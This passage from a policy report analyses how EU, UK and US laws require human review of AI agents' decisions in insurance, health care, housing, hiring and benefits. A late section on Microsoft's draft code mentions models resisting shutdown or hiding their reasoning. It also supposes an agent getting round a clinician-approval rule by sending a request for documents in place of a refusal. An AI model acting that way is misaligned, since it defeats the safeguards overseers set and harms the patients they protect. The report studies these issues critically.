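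The Commission's examples show that small differences in what a tool does can determine whether it counts as high-risk. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies is high-risk, even though the case handler makes the decision. A tool that only summarises medical reports for healthcare benefits can also be exempt, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in them before deciding. The tool that wrote "fit for light work" might therefore be exempt if considered on its own.

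The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly applies this to "agentic AI systems" that work through linked actions. A component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption when it serves the high-risk purpose of the whole system. Only parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed material into the examination of an individual case can still be exempt.

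This is much stricter than Anthropic's policy, which exempts internal summaries from review. It also closes a loophole in that policy that an insurer might use by splitting a refusal between two agents, because the Commission would judge the two agents together if they served a high-risk purpose. Article 14 would then apply, but it does not require a person to review each refusal.

Under the draft, the European Commission will also treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. The Commission says a ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes the banned use. OpenAI and Anthropic allow most of these uses with human review, so on this reading a general agent could itself count as high-risk. Its maker would then have to design it for human oversight instead of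 leaving oversight to the customer.

Customers can also become providers. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, warns that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. If the benefits authority sets up a general-purpose model to assess sickness claims, it may have to design the system for human oversight under Article 14 and meet a provider's separate duties to write technical documentation and assess conformity. This could affect many organisations that think of themselves as users, because configuring an agent now takes little more than written instructions and access to some files.

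The draft is much more lenient about insurance. It treats an agent that sets someone's health insurance premium as high-risk, but not one that decides whether the same insurer pays for an operation. The Commission reasons that checking a claim against the policy terms differs from assessing risk or setting a price, even if the result affects how the customer can use the insurance. This follows the Act's wording closely, but it is a strange result for patients, who may find being refused cover for an operation much worse than paying a higher premium.

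### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems for the uses listed in the Act, including the benefits agent, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

*European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission missed its 2 February deadline for the guidelines, and that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The standards bodies were later still, missing deadlines in April and August 2025. Their work matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

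By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and were still developing the rest. The unfinished standards include prEN 18229-1, which is to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. It has promised the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide.

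This material contains little about agents. The draft guidelines cover how to classify an agent but not how to oversee one. Uuk reports that on 16 November the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed AI agents as a possible topic for future work. A caseworker will not learn from the guidelines or the Forum's discussion whether to check an agent's plan, its notes or only its refusals.

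Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender therefore has a reason to install its agent before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards. That may be difficult because the makers of agents replace the underlying models every few months.

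### Decisions by machine alone

Cornelia Kutterer of the Université Grenoble Alpes suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that people planning AI oversight can take cues from the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the case of the flooded kitchen, an insurer's refusal to pay for the homeowner's insured floor very likely has such an effect.

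The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The conditions are tighter for decisions based on health data and other sensitive information.

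Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture" for a decision to fall outside the article. Otherwise, an insurer could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to click through the decisions. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

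The adjuster who signs the refusal of the homeowner's claim after reading the agent's summary may fail this test, because the photographs are relevant data and the adjuster has not looked at them. If so, the refusal is a solely automated decision even though the adjuster signed it. Senior people in any office learn about cases from good summaries, as an insurer would point out, but a person usually writes those summaries and can be questioned about them.

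In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in the woman's legal protection, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

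The ruling fits the old claims office well. If the insurer buys its fraud risk scores from an outside agency and its clerks refuse nearly every claim above 0.8, the agency's score of 0.82 is probably the decision, even though a clerk writes the letter. The ruling fits the agent's note less well, because "gradual leak" describes a pipe, not a person, and the insurer both produces the note and refuses the claim. But if the adjuster always follows the note, the homeowner is in much the same position as the borrower. The Court also read "decision" broadly enough to include various acts that affect someone, which might cover the letter giving the homeowner fourteen days to find more proof.

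If Article 22 does apply, the insurer could try to rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, to exclude cases where a less intrusive method would work, and adjusters settled claims for a long time without agents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting the article so that the exception could apply even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would also present the rule as a list of cases where fully automated decisions are permitted, instead of a right not to be subject to them. The homeowner would keep her right to human intervention, but the insurer could much more easily let the agent refuse her claim before a person reviewed it.

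The Commission put this change in a separate bill from the one that postponed the AI Act. The regulation that became law in July 2026 amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation safety and machinery, but not the GDPR. The Parliament and the Council must agree separately on the new Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Britain's change of approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. British organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that rely on health data or other sensitive information.

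The British Act also puts the regulators' test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A token signature therefore isn't meaningful involvement in Britain either, but the insurer there usually only has to provide the safeguards.

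A British insurer could let its agent refuse the kitchen claim, tell the homeowner, and wait to see whether she objects. This may use adjusters' time better, since they could spend an hour on each disputed refusal instead of two minutes on every refusal. But it relies on the homeowner knowing that she can object, having the energy to do it while living without a kitchen floor, and realising that the refusal depended on two words in a note she may never have seen.

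The rules lead to different results for three claims that the same kind of agent could handle. The AI Act entries follow the Commission's draft.

| Claim | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | UK 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded kitchen, private home insurance | Not high-risk | No solely automated refusal unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| Operation, private health insurance | Claims handling not high-risk | As above, with tighter conditions for health data | Restricted because of health data |
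| Sickness benefit, public authority | High-risk from 2 December 2027 | As above, with tighter conditions for health data | Restricted because of health data |

### Each action or the whole system

The AI Act requires effective oversight while a system is in use, but does not specify how closely anyone must monitor an agent's actions. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that deployers must be able to show oversight of each action. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data can steal it through a series of steps that each look harmless, so tests of the model before deployment will miss the danger. For every consequential action, the deployer's system should record whether it allowed the action, blocked it or sent it to a person, and why. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool for this purpose, so has an interest in this reading of the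 law.

Remy Wehrung objected on the forum that oversight should begin earlier, with whoever gave the agent those three permissions together. Wehrung compared agents to banks, which regulators supervise through governance and audits of critical actions without reading every employee's keystrokes, and argued that checking everything an agent does would destroy much of its value. Sirkkavaara replied that banks do score every transaction as it happens and pass a small share to staff, and that without a record of actions, outsiders would have to take the deployer's word that its design worked. The two eventually agreed that deployers need both early oversight and monitoring of the agent's actions.

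The sickness benefit claim supports that compromise, though neither method would have reliably prevented the man's first refusal. A log would show when the agent wrote "fit for light work" and which letter it had open, so his lawyer could trace the mistake. An automated check would probably have allowed the note, since writing a note looks harmless. If the agent had also failed to request a specialist's report, the log would contain no entry to flag. The authority could prevent such omissions by making the agent request certain records in every claim, but it could not foresee every misreading.

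The demand for evidence about each action goes somewhat beyond the text of Article 14. That article covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers. Neither mentions single actions. But the power to override an output "in any particular situation" would be worth little if the caseworker could not find the man's case among thousands and see how the agent reached its result. This suggests that the law requires oversight of individual cases, which needs a usable record but not a person watching every step.

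The GDPR is clearer on this point because Article 22 concerns a decision about a particular person. Careful design and a complete log would help the insurer explain why it refused the homeowner's claim, but they would not count as human involvement in the decision. Unless an exception applies, a person has to consider her claim before the insurer can refuse it.

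## What rules for health care, insurance, credit, hiring and legal work demand

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22, so an American's claim to a human decision depends on the state and the kind of decision. In California, a health plan can refuse an operation only if a clinician makes the decision. In Colorado, landlords will soon have to give rejected tenants a human review if they ask for one. A brokerage firm can let software act without anyone approving each step if a named manager supervises the business and is responsible for it. People call all of these human oversight, but an agent that complies with one rule could easily break another.

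### A clinician has to refuse

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) describes it as a ban on denials made "on the sole basis" of AI. That wording alone might let an insurer comply with a token human signature.

According to *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, AI tools may not "autonomously deny, delay, or modify care", and a licensed physician or another competent health professional must make the final decision about medical necessity. That clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) notes that existing law already described a licensed clinician as the person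 who approves, delays or denies requests for care. SB 1120 made it explicit that software could not take the clinician's place.

Suppose a woman in Sacramento needs a knee operation, and her health plan uses an AI agent to review requests for treatment. Her physiotherapist has written a letter saying that eight weeks of exercises did not help, but the agent's note reads "no physiotherapy tried". Under California's SB 1120, the agent cannot refuse her on that basis. A clinician has to decide and must consider her history, including the physiotherapist's letter. The law's wording is aimed at denials, so the plan can probably still let the agent approve operations by itself.

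SB 1120 also covers decisions that delay care. A letter asking the knee patient for more proof, like the one in the kitchen claim, could hold up her operation, so the agent arguably may not send it based on its own judgment of what she needs. Her plan might reply that asking for a missing document is not a judgment about medical necessity. The law as a whole is limited to such judgments, so it does not require a doctor to review a refusal made because her policy lapsed in May.

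Other states have passed similar laws. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review denials based on medical necessity, and the director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Texas went further in September 2025 by forbidding insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. A strict reading of the law could cover the note about physiotherapy as well as the refusal. But the law allows administrative support, and an insurer would say that taking notes qualifies.

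Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans, has much the same rule for the private plans that many of them choose. Before such a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the request. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told plans that an algorithm could assist with these decisions, but that they had to consider the individual patient's circumstances and not rely only on patterns in a larger data set. In April 2025 it declined to adopt further proposed rules about AI. Since January 2026 it has been testing AI in six states to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, and there too only clinicians may refuse a request.

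These rules specify who must decide and, in California, what that person must consider, but not how long the decision should take. Doctors at some insurers have signed refusals within seconds.

California has since extended the principle to treatment. One of the laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed in late September keeps licensed health workers as the decision makers in clinical settings, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he vetoed two other health care bills that unions wanted. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Labor Federation, said afterwards that there was still work to do to "demand human oversight".

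### A person who can change the decision

California's privacy regulator has written a definition of human involvement that applies across many industries. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that uses personal information to replace human decision-making, or to "substantially replace" it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they:

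- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- "review and analyze" the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is close to what European regulators expect under Article 22, but in California a business with a reviewer of this kind is outside the rules on automated decisions altogether. Without one, it can still automate decisions but must tell people beforehand. *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, a guide from the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that the notice must describe how to opt out or, where an exception to the opt-out applies, how to appeal to a human reviewer. California therefore lets a business choose between having a person review every decision and giving people notice and a way to opt out or appeal.

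Suppose a large landlord uses an agent to screen rental applications. One applicant recently changed jobs and went from weekly to monthly pay. The agent reads her payslips and notes "irregular income", and a letting manager reads the note and rejects her. The manager had the authority to accept her but probably did not meet the second condition, because the payslips were relevant and the manager never opened them. If so, the landlord has made an automated decision without giving the required notice.

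National Law Review expects that, in practice, reviewers will be relatively senior. That may overstate the seniority needed, since an employer can give an experienced caseworker the power to overturn a result. But requiring that power excludes the cheapest reviewers, temporary workers who may only escalate a case.

An employer or landlord could not avoid California's rules by calling its system an agent. When a commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to put AI back into the definition, the agency refused. It replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules already apply to any technology, including AI, that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making. The definition is less clear about the steps before a decision, such as a request for a guarantor that makes the applicant give up.

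The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already automate significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) explains. PYMNTS quotes the list of significant decisions, which covers lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The list omits home insurance, so these rules don't help the owner of the flooded kitchen.

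### A person who hears the complaint

Colorado's law defines review more strictly but applies that definition to fewer cases. The state's original AI Act, passed in 2024, never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops many of the old procedural duties, including impact assessments.

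Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who is trained for it and can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output and its limitations. They must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output".

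A reviewer who must examine the primary evidence cannot rely on an agent's summary alone. A letting manager in Denver who reads only "irregular income" has not reviewed the case, because the primary evidence is the payslips. However, the requirement covers only "available" evidence. If the agent never asked the applicant for her new employment contract, the manager can review everything in the file and still miss the document that explains her pay.

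The ban on defaulting to the output goes further than the EU's AI Act, which requires only awareness of automation bias. It will also be hard to enforce. A manager who agrees with the agent in 98 cases out of 100 may be deferring to it, or the agent may be right, and no one could tell which without knowing the correct answers.

The Colorado applicant gets this review only after the landlord has rejected her, only if she asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The landlord has thirty days to tell her that the technology played a part and how to request a review, and by then someone else may be living in the flat. A landlord who bought the agent to save on staff might also argue that having a manager reread every rejected file is not commercially reasonable. The attorney general must adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027, and they will matter a good deal if they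 explain what "commercially reasonable" means.

Much of the agent's preparatory work could fall outside Colorado's law, which exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. But a related exemption for summaries does not apply if the system produces a classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome, and a label such as "irregular income" looks like a classification. Colorado's exemption for summaries is narrower than Anthropic's exemption for internal summaries.

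Colorado's law exempts a chatbot that gives consumers information or recommendations if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. OpenAI and Anthropic permit use in many such decisions with human review, so a chatbot that relied on their policies alone might not qualify. Companies that sell systems for these decisions must give customers instructions for meaningful human review, where applicable.

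Insurers and health care organisations largely avoid the new Colorado law's requirements. Insurers already subject to a state law against unfair discrimination by algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The kitchen claim is therefore probably outside the new right to review, even though the law lists insurance claims among its subjects. The law also exempts most organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions. Lenders fare worse. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new law removes the 2024 act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities.

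The duty to offer review adds to what federal law requires of lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons, but it does not require a person to come up with them. A bank's AI agent could reject a borrower and write a letter accurately explaining why without breaking that act. In Colorado, the borrower will also be able to ask for a person to look at the evidence.

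### Washington and the states

The federal government has tried to discourage laws like Colorado's. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's original act for criticism. Goodwin counts the administration's efforts to override state laws among the pressures that led Colorado to rewrite the act. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI laws.

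The courts are another threat. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Colorado legislation, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the January start. The laws on clinicians look safer because states have long regulated insurance and medical practice, and these laws mostly restate who may practise medicine.

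### Firing, hiring and app work

American employers can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so California's new rule on firing is unusual. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed SB 947, which limits the use of AI in firing, on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) says the bill bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers and requires human verification when such systems assist.

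Allwork.Space reported before the signing that verification would require a human reviewer to investigate independently and corroborate the decision, using sources such as managers' evaluations and personnel records. If an AI agent in a warehouse flagged a packer for three late arrivals, for example, the reviewer couldn't just confirm the count. Shift records might show that a supervisor had moved the packer's start time from six to seven and that the packer was therefore not late. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, an employer who cannot corroborate the output may not use it against the worker.

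Accounts of the bill differ on what triggers this duty. McNerney's office refers to systems that "assist" in a decision, but Allwork.Space refers to employers who primarily rely on the output. The difference matters for agents because a manager who already has several complaints about the packer and adds the agent's count to them is using its assistance, but could deny relying primarily on it. The rules were due to start on 1 July 2027.

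SB 947 concerns people who already have jobs. In hiring, California's rules have prohibited discrimination through automated systems since October 2025 (CDF Labor Law, 2026). These rules regulate the results of hiring decisions. From January, the state's privacy regulations will add duties for employers who automate hiring without human involvement, but will exempt some hiring tools from the opt-out. Colorado will let rejected applicants request a review.

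In the earlier example, a recruiter's agent ranks 400 applicants. Anthropic's contract requires review before the recruiter acts on the ranking, but Colorado's law lets the recruiter reject the 380 whose applications nobody has read and then reconsider any who complain. If nine complain, only those nine get a careful review, and the applicants the agent misjudged may not be among them.

The European Union has stricter rules to protect people who get work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review of this and certain other decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the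 effects of their automated systems, and protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding the systems' decisions. The AI Act gives overseers authority, but does not address what happens to them if their employer thinks they use it too often.

If an agent offers a courier fewer deliveries each week, he may quit without the platform ever terminating his account. The directive partly covers this by requiring platforms to monitor and regularly evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, but it doesn't require a human to decide who gets each delivery.

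### Someone who has to answer for it

Financial regulators focus more on who is in charge than on who approves each act. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, requires every firm to maintain a system of supervision and assign qualified people to run it, whether the work is done by staff or with AI. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA named agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, track what agents do and restrict what they can access. A firm could reasonably respond by requiring human approval for trades above a certain size and letting the agent handle the rest.

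American bank supervisors have said less about agents specifically. Their guidance on model risk covers how banks should test and control the models they rely on. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software and stands to gain if banks worry about gaps in the guidance, says the latest version, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, a bank's old scoring formula gets closer scrutiny under the guidance than an agent that reads payslips and writes to customers. The bank would still have to follow credit law and run its business safely.

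In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Those rules make a senior manager personally responsible for each important area of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager does not have to read the files. For an insurer's head of claims, reasonable steps might mean testing the agent before launch, rereading a sample of refusals and stopping the agent when complaints rise. A person might never look at the homeowner's claim unless data protection law entitles her to that, but the head of claims would have a strong personal reason to make sure the agent could tell a burst pipe from a gradual leak.

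This duty is most personal for lawyers. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, a lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers' assistance meets the lawyer's own professional obligations. The association's July 2024 opinion applies this rule to generative AI. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer may check a list of meeting dates lightly but must read the cases cited in a brief.

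In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing and, by signing, certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up and then stood by the citations. The High Court in England warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite false material risk sanctions ranging from public admonition to referral to the police.

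If the homeowner hires a lawyer to dispute the insurer's refusal, the lawyer's agent can find the policy, request the water company's log and draft the claim. The lawyer must still be able to say that the cases exist and the facts have support, which in practice means opening the sources. Unlike the insurer's adjuster, who has to check somebody else's recommendation, the lawyer adopts the draft as their own work and is responsible to the judge for all of it, including the parts the agent wrote.

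### The same mistake under three rules

An agent made the same kind of mistake with the knee patient, the rental applicant and the homeowner. It read a document and wrote a few wrong words in a note. Three of the American rules treat these cases very differently. California's privacy law exempts most medical records that health privacy law already protects, which explains one of the entries below.

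| Refusal | California SB 1120 | California privacy regulations | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee operation, private health plan | Clinician must decide | Largely exempt | Largely exempt |
| Rental flat, large landlord | Not covered | Person considers each case, or the landlord gives notice and an opt-out or appeal | Human review on request, after the refusal |
| Flooded kitchen, home insurance | Not covered | Not a listed decision | Insurer probably counts as compliant |

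The patient has the best chance of having the mistake corrected before it hurts her, because a clinician has to see her clinical history. In California, the rental applicant's chances depend on which option the landlord chose. In Colorado, the applicant gets a review only after she is refused, but a reviewer who follows the law would then check her payslips and see that she is paid once a month.

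None of the three helps the homeowner. Her main protection is general insurance law, which requires insurers to investigate claims reasonably but does not usually require a person to do it. The AI company's contract may therefore be the only text that requires a human to review the refusal of her claim, and she is not a party to it.

### What an agent could do alone

Agents are easiest to use under rules that make a person answerable. The broker, the British insurer and their managers can let an agent complete whole tasks if they can show that they supervised it properly. If the agent proves more reliable than the staff it replaced, these rules allow the firm to check less. The lawyer has less freedom, because every court filing needs a signature, but can let an agent handle much of the work that never reaches a judge.

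Rules that provide for an appeal also let an agent make the first decision alone. In Colorado, a landlord needs a trained reviewer only for people who appeal. California's privacy regulations also let an agent decide alone if the business gives people notice and lets them opt out. To avoid those duties, the business must have a person analyse the relevant information in every case, and an agent doesn't meet that requirement, however accurate it is.

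Laws that reserve a decision for a clinician or a human bar the agent from refusing an operation or closing a courier's account. These laws apply however well the agent performs, so it could make such decisions only if a legislature or regulator relaxed the laws, as regulators in Utah and England have begun to do for a few services. But except for the Texas law on its strictest reading, none of them clearly stops the agent from preparing the case. For example, a clinician must consider the knee patient's history, but the agent may have decided which parts of it to request.

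## The case for keeping the requirement and making review real

Few defenders of human review are happy with how it works now. Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) calls human review a fundamental safeguard against machines' inappropriate judgments about people, but argues that neither law does enough about its quality. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which warns that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions and explains what that person would need.

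Doctors and unions also want human review. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, which leaves decisions to refuse care to clinicians, and the state's labour federation has promised to keep demanding human oversight in the workplace. There are four arguments for review, and only some of them support requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect.

### Facts the system was not built to weigh

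*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports a common hope that people judge single or unusual cases better than AI systems do. This is most plausible for the scoring program in the old claims office. If its form has no field for a pressure surge in the street, the surge cannot affect the score, but a clerk who hears about it can take it into account. An organisation also cannot count on the system to pass unusual cases to a person. The EDPS warns that a system may not hand over a case such as that of a welfare claimant whose hardship nobody has documented, unless its designers have built in a way to do so.

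The argument is weaker against an agent, which can read a letter about almost anything. Given the water company's log, the claims agent would probably have connected the surge with the split pipe. Its mistake was not requesting the log. An adjuster who knows the street might request it, but one who reads only the finished file would not see the log either.

The homeowner is the person most likely to know the unusual fact, so a good appeal could often bring it out. She explains about the pipe, an adjuster requests the log, and the insurer pays a few weeks late. But this only helps people who appeal. Families who sued the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over its use of an algorithm alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial. (UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.)

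The argument therefore supports prior human approval where a mistake would be hard to undo or where few people are likely to object. The EDPS considers oversight most important when a person can intervene before the output takes effect. It accepts that organisations with very large caseloads may have to check a sample afterwards, but warns that errors in the other cases can then go unnoticed.

### A hearing from someone who can answer

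Even if the agent is right more often than the adjusters, the homeowner may want to put her case to someone who can explain the refusal, recognise a bad reason and change the result. The GDPR's right to express a view and contest an automated decision rests on a similar idea.

An agent could also listen to her, and might explain the policy more clearly than a tired adjuster. If it had the power to reverse the refusal, it might even change its conclusion. A good agent may be enough if the purpose of a hearing is to get the facts right, but however well it performs, it can't replace a person if the insurer owes her an answer from someone who takes responsibility for it. Many people with a claim for spoiled food would presumably prefer the agent's faster answer.

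Having an adjuster approve each refusal does not give the homeowner a hearing, since the adjuster could study her photographs for an hour without speaking to her. An appeal does, if it comes soon enough. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before stopping welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed them to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need and the medical evidence was mostly written.

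Those rulings do not bind private insurers, but the reasoning is useful for them too. A family that cannot use its kitchen has a stronger case for being heard before the insurer denies its claim than a customer with a fridge of spoiled food, who can wait for an appeal.

### A person who made the decision

The third argument is that if nobody decided to refuse the claim, nobody is responsible for the refusal. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation, and could choose an action and carry it out.

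This account is an argument against much current review as well as full automation. An adjuster who sees only the agent's summary does not know enough, so signing off does not make them morally responsible for the mistake in the photographs. People in that position seem to feel this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The EDPS wants organisations to investigate why their oversight failed instead of scapegoating the reviewer.

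Scholars call this the problem of "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. People must also be able to trace its actions to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible.

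Neither condition requires a person to approve every act. An insurer's head of claims who understood the agent and answered for it could meet the second condition. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to share responsibility. But the argument requires that someone had real power before the refusal went out. An appeal doesn't meet that requirement, because the officer who hears it is responsible only for the decision on appeal.

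Defenders of case-by-case review could reply that a head of claims responsible for 40,000 refusals a year never decided to refuse this homeowner. That reply seems strong when the decision is to refuse a patient an operation. It is less convincing for a small claim, where the homeowner mainly needs someone to correct the mistake and pay.

### A limit on speed

An adjuster who spends twenty minutes on each refusal can issue 24 in an eight-hour day. An agent acting alone could issue thousands in the same day, all with the same mistake. Because review takes time, it limits harm even if the adjuster never catches an error.

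US Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito made this argument about surveillance in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car. He wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been practical, since following someone for weeks was too expensive to do often. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, removed a similar limit. The welfare agency had been contacting about 20,000 people a year about possible overpayments, and automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. Many of the debts turned out to be unlawful.

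Of the four arguments, this one depends most clearly on approval before the agent acts. Appeals do little to slow an agent down, and after a week of bad decisions there may be too many for anyone to hear. But prior approval slows the agent only if the review itself is slow, and an adjuster who signs every three seconds hardly limits it.

A regulator could get much the same effect without reviewers by capping the number of refusals an insurer may issue in a day. Defenders could answer that a cap stops good and bad refusals alike, while a reviewer at least has a chance of telling them apart. Delay can also do harm. If the knee patient's request waits three weeks for a clinician, she is in pain for three more weeks. So it makes sense to let favourable decisions through at once, as Anthropic's policy does in a few cases, and delay only unfavourable ones.

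### What Microsoft has proposed

A limit of this kind is useless if the agent can get around it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which is to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

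Suppose a health plan requires a clinician to approve every refusal, and none is available on a Friday night. An agent that followed Microsoft's principle would leave the knee patient's request undecided rather than replace the refusal with a letter asking for more documents to close the task. She would still have to wait, but the plan could not refuse her without a clinician's approval.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it opened the consultation. The rules also mainly concern people's control over the model, not review of decisions about customers, so a model could accept every order to shut down and still write "gradual leak".

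Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for every agent to have an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits, and the highest-consequence systems would have an external "safety brake". These proposals would help with the responsibility argument, since the homeowner's lawyer could find out who owned the agent. But the proposals would not give her a hearing, because the owner would not have to read her claim.

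### What an employer would have to provide

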